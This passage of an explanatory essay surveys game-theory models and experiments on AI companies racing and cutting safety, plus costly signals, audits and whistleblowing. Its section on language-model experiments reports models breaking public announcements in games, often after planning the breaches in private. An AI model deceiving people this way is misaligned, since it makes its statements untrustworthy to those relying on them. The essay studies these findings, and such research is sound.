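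In some cases, learning the other team's capability as well as its own makes a team's race safer. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both, though it is lowest, at 50 per cent, if they know neither. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

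Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could sometimes keep their knowledge private, but they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The teams in their model also choose a safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to conclude that AI companies should hide everything from each other.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. A firm continues while progress raises its profits faster than it risks losing them. For example, if progress adds 3 per cent a month to profits, a firm continues when the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a month. Once the risk reaches 3 per cent, it would stop if its rival did too. When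 each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. Both may continue until disaster is certain if they would learn too slowly that the other had stopped.

A leading company may cut safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a company may find it worthwhile to stop if it learns that its rival has stopped. Ding's working paper *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) groups another working paper, *The simple game theory of AI race* (Biais, Landier and Vives, 2026), with other dynamic models of how gaps in what competitors can observe affect their risk-taking and restraint. These models take the gaps as given, but Ding's model lets a company decide whether to publish a warning about a dangerous ability. Ding finds that even a truthful warning can make a rival speed up.

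### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI, so the teams can't compare winning with nobody building it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms for which achieving AGI may be worse than nobody achieving it. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

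Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers helps explain this. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that a disaster is worth −200 to every company, and that the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Even the winner then has an expected value of −20, so every company would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while three rivals carry on expects −80. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects −65. Joining would still be the better choice if it raised the chance of disaster to 46 per cent.

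This explains how executives can warn about AI while spending billions on it. A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that its leaders don't believe their warnings. They may think the race is a mistake and still prefer joining it to staying out while others race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical market size, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed, but above that size they add to the danger. A government that restricts chips to slow the race could therefore make it less safe if there are few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public AI project could also encourage private firms to be more careful, according to the article.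 Officials would need to know which side of the critical size the industry is on, which nobody has measured.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result about more firms comes from dividing a fixed pool of resources among them. AI companies have kept attracting new money, so Gan's model, in which each added lab brings its own compute, is a useful comparison. It starts from a scenario in which three labs racing at full speed have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

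| Number of labs | Share of compute in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

Each lab in this model considers only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as more labs join. Each new lab also gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from.

The jump from 11 to 95 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's part of it shrinks when another joins. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger instead, the share of compute it puts into capability research can fall as the number of labs grows, although total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. The labs in the model also earn nothing from serving customers, so four labs put 95 per cent of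 their compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety and none into serving customers, which no real company could afford for long.

Gan's estimate of how strongly the prize drives the race also depends on an assumption. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then makes the prize important enough to produce that result. In the baseline, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that cuts the hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by about 0.083. The prize accounts for 0.075 of that figure. Labs choosing a single speed together would accept the month for a cut of 0.0025. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to split their compute this way, but it doesn't measure the contest's actual strength.

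The model also points to a problem with proposals to set a minimum level of safety spending. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. That is a large improvement, but it would be larger if the labs did not also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. This again leaves no compute for customers, so a real company would probably increase capability research by less. Still, a rule on safety spending that ignores speed may achieve less than its supporters expect.

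*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI products whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings an advantage, firms may release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also wait and learn from what happens to its rivals, and then too few firms may enter the market. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro launches look more like the case where firms rush to be first, although the claim that OpenAI moved its launch to get ahead of Google is still an allegation.

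### When customers reward safety

The models so far leave out customers who reward safety. Tsoy's model of businesses that build on a shared AI model is the best case for competition. The businesses could be, for example, travel agencies that each pay for their own chatbot's errors. The AI supplier decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

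An agency with a safer chatbot gains partly by taking business from the others, so the agencies do more safety training than would suit the industry as a whole. Suppose the agencies' services are moderately similar (*γ* = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, and the agencies do at least some training themselves. Under Tsoy's formulas, the model behind each chatbot then gets 15 per cent more safety training than would maximise industry profits if there are two agencies, and 53 per cent more if there are five.

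In this model, competition pushes safety above the level that suits the industry, but adding competitors can still lower safety. Each chatbot gets 17 per cent less training with five agencies than with two, because each agency sells less when it has more competitors and so gains less from lowering its accident costs. With enough agencies, the supplier does the training instead, because its work helps all of them at once, and total training can rise again.

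The agencies are also customers, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which are suppliers. Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, so it shows how competition between customers affects safety, not how competition between frontier companies does. That supplier isn't liable for accidents and benefits from safety only through its fees. The agencies know how much safety training the supplier has done, which real customers often can't check.

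Taken together, the models suggest when competition helps:

| | Competition tends to raise safety | Competition tends to lower safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The company or its paying customers | Mostly outsiders, or the whole industry |
| What customers can see | Which product is safer | Very little before they buy |
| What being first is worth | Little, because customers switch easily | Most of the market |
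| What safety work does to the launch | Little or no delay | Delays it while rivals go ahead |

Competition could lead a frontier company to improve the everyday safety of its products while underfunding research on controlling much more capable future systems, the work OpenAI gave to its Superalignment team. A bank that buys an AI model will notice if it invents figures, so the developer has a good reason to fix that, but research on future systems doesn't benefit the bank this year.

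### What the models leave out

These models explain why a company might invest little in safety, but not yet why it would talk as if it invested a lot. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level without communicating with anyone, and the model includes no governments, employees or journalists as an audience.

Bueno de Mesquita comes closest to explaining the gap between what companies say about safety and what they invest in it. He told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to give up safety, as in the earlier example of two companies. That doesn't explain why a company would promise a fifth of its compute to safety, or describe its testing as more thorough than it was.

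If the 2013 model were extended to let teams make claims about their safety levels, the leader would have a reason to exaggerate its own. Suppose a team with a lead of 0.2 convinced its rival that its safety level was 0.9 when it was really 0.5. The rival would think it could win with a level just under 0.7, when it actually needed to go below 0.3. But a rival that understood this incentive would have no reason to believe the leader.

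## Experiments with people and language models in a simple race

In the equilibrium models, each company works out its best choice from what it expects its rivals to do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who copy whoever is doing well, much as a company might copy a competitor's faster release schedule.

### A race in which success spreads

Two developers race over a number of rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*. In each round a developer plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs *c*. Playing unsafe avoids this cost and makes the developer *s* times as fast. Every round, the two also split a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A developer that always plays unsafe loses all its earnings with probability *p*, the risk of disaster, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In the main example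 *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *B* is 10,000.

The model has a population of 100 developers. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers compare their results with each other's, and the better another strategy has done, the more likely they are to switch to it.

When the prize is close and dwarfs the income along the way, only the speed and the risk matter much. Count as 1 what each of two safe developers earns per round from its half of the prize. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and would each earn 1.5, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, so it expects 3(1 − *p*) and the safe one gets nothing. At a risk of 60 per cent, a developer's payoffs are:

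| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 1 | 0 |
| Plays unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. More generally, two safe developers each earn more than two unsafe ones when 1 > 1.5(1 − *p*), which means a risk above 33 per cent. But safe play tends to spread only if it also earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1 + 0 > 3(1 − *p*) + 1.5(1 − *p*), or a risk above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe play takes over, although every developer would earn more if all were safe.

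Conditional safety doesn't change these thresholds, because one slow round is enough to lose the prize. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, since a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

Han and colleagues call the region where the risk is below 33 per cent the "innovation zone" and argue against regulating there. However, they count only the developers' earnings. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe developers each earn 1.2 instead of 1, but a disaster that cost outsiders more than a third of the prize would outweigh that gain.

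The model also includes a crude audit, which sometimes exposes an unsafe developer and takes away its benefit for that round. The audit has almost no effect when the prize is close. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round and the benefit only 4, so losing just the benefit is too small a penalty to deter anyone. Detection matters much more when the prize is far off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of later models of this kind, warns that punishing all unsafe play can also hold back beneficial innovation.

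### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game played for real money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. A safe choice moved a company one step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds.

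The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. Its chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

If A plays safe and B plays unsafe in a round, they split a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. B gets 2.4, while A gets 1.6 and spends 1 on safety, which leaves 0.6. (Two safe companies get 1 each, and two unsafe ones get 2 each.) If this happens in the sixth round, after both companies have played safe in the first five, and the race then ends, B wins by 6.5 steps to 6 and has 107.4 points including the prize. B has played unsafe in one of six rounds, so if the maximum risk is 60 per cent, its own risk is 10 per cent. Its expected score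 is therefore 96.7 points, while A gets 5.6. If B had stayed safe, each would have had 56.

Even with a maximum of 90 per cent, B would expect 91.3 points. Under these rules, a company can therefore gain a lot by cutting safety once at the right moment, but it scores very badly if it cuts safety all the time. With the same maximum, two companies that always play unsafe expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 each if both always play safe.

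From the second round on, participants played unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The share was 64 per cent in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56 per cent in each of the other two. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants were not. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

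The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Participants whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

These findings come from exploratory analyses and are less certain than they look. In a second regression, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to unsafe play throughout, the link with the opponent's last move is about half as strong and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

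The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Participants who were behind played unsafe more often when both companies had just played safe, but this result is significant only with some sets of controls. When the participant had just played unsafe, those who were behind played unsafe slightly less often. The rules alone could also produce such an effect, because a company that is sure to lose cannot suffer a setback and so risks nothing by playing unsafe.

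### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Most of the models are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier". The table shows how often some of them played unsafe. Its last three columns cover whole races, except that the figures for people start from the second round.

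| Player | First five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time. Opus nearly always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best that two identical players can do together by always making the same choice. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two companies that always play unsafe expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by playing safe.

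Pham and colleagues show that the average is misleading for GPT-5.4-nano, the model that looks most human by that measure. They sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which people used. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of these patterns, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into just three.

Neither people nor most of the language models behaved as the evolutionary theory predicts. When imitation is strong, a version of the theory adapted to this game predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han can match the human results more closely only by making imitation so weak and noisy that payoffs hardly affect which strategy spreads.

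The prompt had a much larger effect on the models than measured risk attitudes had on people. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because one sentence about the executive can outweigh the incentives, a model's choices in this game are weak evidence of what competition does.

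It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Newer models probably do better.

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five companies, though only with the two small OpenAI models.

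| Companies | Each company's round payoff if all are safe | If all are unsafe | GPT-5-nano plays unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of companies, as the theory would suggest. Each figure combines three risk levels with only ten races at each, so small differences may be chance. A more serious problem is that adding companies also shrinks the profit from playing safe, because the market benefit stays at 4 however many companies share it and each safe company still pays 1. When all five companies in a race play safe, each loses money every round. Thinner margins would therefore have explained a rise in unsafe play just as well as rivalry would.

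### What transfers to companies

The experiments test whether players cut safety but not whether they misrepresent it, because players could make no promises and learned after every round what their rivals had done. In the role-play game about AI development, by contrast, teams could praise safety in public while neglecting it in secret.

The human result most relevant to real companies is the tendency to match an unsafe opponent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks include something similar, as both allow weaker safeguards if rivals have weaker ones. But participants in the experiment knew exactly what their opponent had done, while a company has to guess from launch dates, system cards and rumours. It may therefore cut its own safety work because it wrongly believes a rival has done so.

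The human experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to race for, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. A simple control would give both companies 50 points regardless of who finished ahead and keep the other rules the same. If people still played unsafe 56 per cent of the time at the higher risks, the race would be a poor explanation for their choices.

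The game also leaves out harm to others, since participants who played unsafe risked only their own earnings. People might be more careful if a setback also hurt strangers, or less careful if strangers bore most of the harm. A real company in second place could also cause a disaster, which the game doesn't allow. Finally, one person deciding alone for a bonus of a few pounds is very different from a board deciding with investors, lawyers and safety staff involved.

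### Adding announcements, audits and regulators

No published experiment with people appears to have added announcements, audits or a regulator to this race. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, commitments, monitoring and liability as subjects for future work. An experiment could let each company announce its safety choice while keeping its actual choice hidden, with random checks on some companies. The difference between announced and actual safety would directly measure the gap.

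Experiments with language models have added some of these features, but mostly in other games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six standard games of conflict and cooperation. The models broke their public promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually to their own advantage. But the experimenters had assigned the promises, so this measures how often models break commitments they did not choose.

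In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a private plan, made their own announcement and then acted in each of ten rounds. One of the games resembles paying for shared safety research. Each player decides how much to put into a common pool, which grows and is then divided among everyone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round, but fewer than one in ten by the end, after repeatedly seeing the results. Llama 4 Maverick kept breaking more than 80 per cent. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already written over 90 per cent of the breaches into their private plans.

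However, breaking an announcement isn't always selfish. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama players announced that they would order expensive meals but then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to AI policy, with 1,535 scenarios that include races to build autonomous weapons. The researchers tested messages, contracts, penalties, payments and a trusted mediator by describing each in the prompt. The mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, worked best and raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Messages and contracts backfired in scenarios modelled on the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and a promise to be careful can tempt the rival to be reckless. When models were told that the other side would give way, they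 often did not, and collisions, in which neither side gives way, rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play regulators, developers and users. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users' trust was conditional than when users trusted them fully. Concluding from this that the public should trust AI companies more would be risky, because a change of prompt easily alters what language models do in such games.

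## When a company's statements about safety can be believed

Unlike players in the race experiment, customers and governments rarely see how careful an AI company has been or how much it spends on safety. The company's claims to be careful don't bind it, so if it needs the money elsewhere, it can cut safety spending and keep making the same claims.

Even a company's own directors may not know what it does. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

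### An audit that only careful companies take

Suppose that being believed when it says it is careful is worth 3 units to an AI company, in sales, recruits and goodwill from officials. Saying so costs nothing, so careful and careless companies both do it, and listeners can't tell them apart. Now suppose companies can also take an audit. Passing it costs a careful company 1 unit, mostly in staff time, and a careless company 4, because it has to do, or convincingly fake, the work it skipped. The careful company gains 2 by taking the audit and the careless one would lose 1, so only the careful company takes it, and people can believe the result.

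The audit stops working if it becomes easy to pass. If auditors start accepting written policies as proof, so that passing costs either kind of company only 1, both will pass. If half of all companies are careful, a company that has passed is then as likely to be careless as careful, and every company is paying for an audit that provides no information. The decline can also be gradual. If a careless company's cost falls only from 4 to 2, and a pass is worth 3 times the probability that its holder is careful, half of the careless companies will take the audit. A company that has passed then has a two-in-three chance of being careful.

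*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* tests a similar effect in hiring and start-up funding. It builds on the economist Michael Spence's idea that a signal is informative when some senders find it harder to produce than others do. When candidates could use generative AI to write their pitches, evaluators had more trouble recognizing real expertise. The lost information was equivalent to a 4 to 9 per cent increase in screening errors.

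A signal can also fail when its cost stays the same. If a share sale raises the value of being believed from 3 to 5, some careless companies will find it worth paying 4 for the signal. So an audit that was strict enough for a start-up may be too weak for a company about to go public.

### *Decoding Intentions* and OpenAI's board

In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. They describe four kinds, and each has a weakness when a company uses it to show that it cares about safety.

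| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example from the paper | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promising to test its models | It may be able to rewrite the promise cheaply |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities | It may not use them much |
| Installment costs | Over the following years | Lasting verification, or accounting for the use of AI chips | It can stop paying |
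| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them | Investing in models that people can interpret | It might have done this anyway, to improve the product |

Most of the promises AI companies have made about safety limit what they can do later, but often only weakly. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its promise to pause development. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute to safety research could have been an installment cost, meaning a continuing expense that a company commits to in advance, if OpenAI had set a yearly amount and let outsiders check it.

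Imbrie and colleagues compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had signaled a commitment to safety. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers valued it, but the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it as a signal. After that launch, competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its reviews. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, and Imbrie and colleagues classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur.

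The delay is fairly persuasive, because a company that cared only about early revenue would have had little reason to wait. Still, outsiders can't easily rule out ordinary reasons such as an unfinished product or a chip shortage, and a reputation for caution can help a company recruit safety researchers.

Toner praised a competitor in a paper while sitting on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism, which cites the New York Times, Altman wrote in an email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. The Decoder, drawing on the New Yorker, reports that Altman then met directors one by one to seek Toner's removal. The directors compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board fired him that November,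 and Toner lost her seat after he returned. She has since said that the press overplayed the paper's role. A director's praise for a competitor is easier to believe than a company's praise for itself, because the director has something to lose.

Later events weakened both of the paper's examples. System cards became routine, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists them for image generators and minor updates as well as for its main models. A missing card is therefore more informative than a published one. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, Steven Adler told TechCrunch (2025) that system cards were the industry's "main tool for transparency" but that each company could decide whether to publish them. Anthropic delayed Claude when it was a small company with little revenue to lose. It now tells investors that its success depends on having the best models, so the delay is much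 weaker evidence about what it would do today.

Jan Leike's later move to Anthropic did favor the company. Fortune (2024) reported that he joined in the same month he left OpenAI. He knew from the inside how OpenAI treated safety research, but he could not yet know how Anthropic would treat it.

### When a warning helps a rival

A true statement about safety can also hurt the company that makes it, by revealing something useful to competitors. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A rival that sees such a warning as advertising may also conclude that it is falling behind.

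Ding models this problem with two laboratories. Laboratory A tests its system and may find proof of a dangerous ability. A also knows whether its research is advanced, but laboratory B doesn't. If A has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the danger without directly revealing A's progress. Defenders respond by fixing the flaw, while B decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up.

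A's gain from warning, *b*, consists of its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward. Warning also has a reporting cost, for such things as independent checks, which varies from case to case. A loses something if B accelerates, and loses more if A is advanced, because it has a lead to protect. B gains more from accelerating if A is advanced, but a proven danger makes accelerating riskier for B too.

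The result holds only if dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories and B prefers its normal pace when it has no news. A's lead must also be small enough for B to catch up, since otherwise a sign of A's progress would discourage B. Under these conditions, B sometimes accelerates after a warning if it would accelerate after seeing a dangerous finding picked at random, and never does otherwise.

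In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and B benefits from accelerating if the chance that A is advanced is above 60 per cent. The value of *b* is 4, and the reporting cost can be anything from 0 to 12. B's acceleration reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1.

If B never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn whenever reporting cost less than 4. Advanced laboratories would then send 70 per cent of the warnings, so B should accelerate. If B always accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn only when reporting cost less than 1, and the others when it cost less than 3. Advanced laboratories would then send only 44 per cent of the warnings, so B should not accelerate. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18 per cent of their dangerous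 findings and the others 28 per cent, so the laboratories with the most to lose publish the smallest share. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it has found nothing dangerous.

An outside reward for reporting, such as a subsidy, produces more warnings but also makes B more likely to accelerate after each one. The table compares the risk of an accident with the risk in a world where nobody can send warnings.

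| Outside reward for reporting | B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 (the safest reward) | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 (so that *b* is 4) | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 8% | −0.159 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk if they bring no outside reward. Laboratory A also suffers from accidents and loses something by reporting, so it warns only if the fix benefits it more than a faster rival endangers it. If warning also brings publicity or legal protection, a laboratory may warn for that reward even when the warning doesn't lower the risk. A warning also may not lower the overall risk if it protects A's own users while the faster race endangers other people. If Altman was right that Anthropic's announcement was marketing, the model doesn't guarantee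 that the announcement lowered the risk.

In the last row of the table, A can also warn defenders confidentially, without telling B. A confidential report prevents fewer accidents than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. But if B often accelerated after public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and responding to the public warnings would no longer be worthwhile for B. B can therefore accelerate only rarely, and the reduction in risk becomes more than six times as large.

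All these effects are small in absolute terms, partly because few projects in the example produce a warning. There is also little real-world evidence for them. OpenAI expanded its program for trusted cybersecurity users shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but it had been running that program since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark results, so OpenAI didn't need to infer its progress from the warning. Ding's clearest case of a company reacting to a rival's progress comes from mathematics, where OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

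### How much rivals should know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when rivals know more about each other's capabilities. They adapt the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues so that the faster side doesn't always win. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the faster one wins with probability

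1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*)),

where *d* is its lead in speed, *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With a lead of 0.2, the faster state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of winning.

When capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when the parameter *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because safety is then a public good that each side would like the other to provide. This fits AI, since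 several companies run risky experiments before anyone has won.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to illustrate the danger of an unverified boast. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its lead, but it had no lead to prove. The launch of Sputnik, a real demonstration by a close rival, also made the United States speed up. The theory is hard to test with examples like these because it can explain a race after either a bluff or a real demonstration.

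For AI companies, the effect of disclosure depends on whether outsiders learn about a company's capabilities or its precautions. If the leaders are close and the race is decisive, publishing more about capabilities could make them less careful. Proof that a rival is doing its safety work should make companies more careful, especially those that say they will be careful if others are. Proof that a rival has stopped can also help, because without it the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can end up in a war of attrition.

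### Auditors with access to the records

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check companies' safety claims against confidential information. They worry that careful developers now spend money on safety while less careful ones spend less and make similar claims. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system and reading a limited set of internal documents. At the second, auditors spend months on the company, interview staff, repeat some of its tests and see records of how it allocates compute. The third level, which involves several years of oversight, and the fourth, which is meant to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

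A second-level audit could have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's Superalignment team, because auditors could have compared the compute records with what OpenAI had promised. They could also have found out which zeros in the White House study meant "not done" and which meant "not disclosed". A first-level audit would probably have missed the compute shortage. Even at the second level, auditors are more likely to catch mistakes than fraud, and they can't judge whether a company spends enough on safety until someone sets a standard.

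Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become easy to pass. They point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the safeguards they propose would also restrict auditors.

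Government testing can play a similar role. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an executive order in June called on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release, reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. A 30-day wait burdens a careless company about as much as a careful one, so agreeing to it does little to show which kind a company is. Testing can distinguish them only if it is good enough to find what a careless company missed and a bad result has consequences for that company.

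### Whistleblowers

Almost everything outsiders know about Superalignment's compute came from people who had worked on the team or closely with it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes individual workers, along with governments and universities, in the system through which signals about AI companies pass. Workers are unusually well placed to compare their company's statements with its actions.

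Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to speak out. It should help most in exposing promises that a company has secretly broken and cases where managers have overruled safety staff. It would do less to expose low spending on safety, because a small safety budget is usually legal, and employees who have never seen a larger one may find nothing to report. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but a complaint that safety researchers got too few chips might not qualify as a report of serious danger. Employees can also be mistaken or bear a grudge, so whistleblowers may be most useful for telling an auditor which records to check.

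### What the state laws would expose

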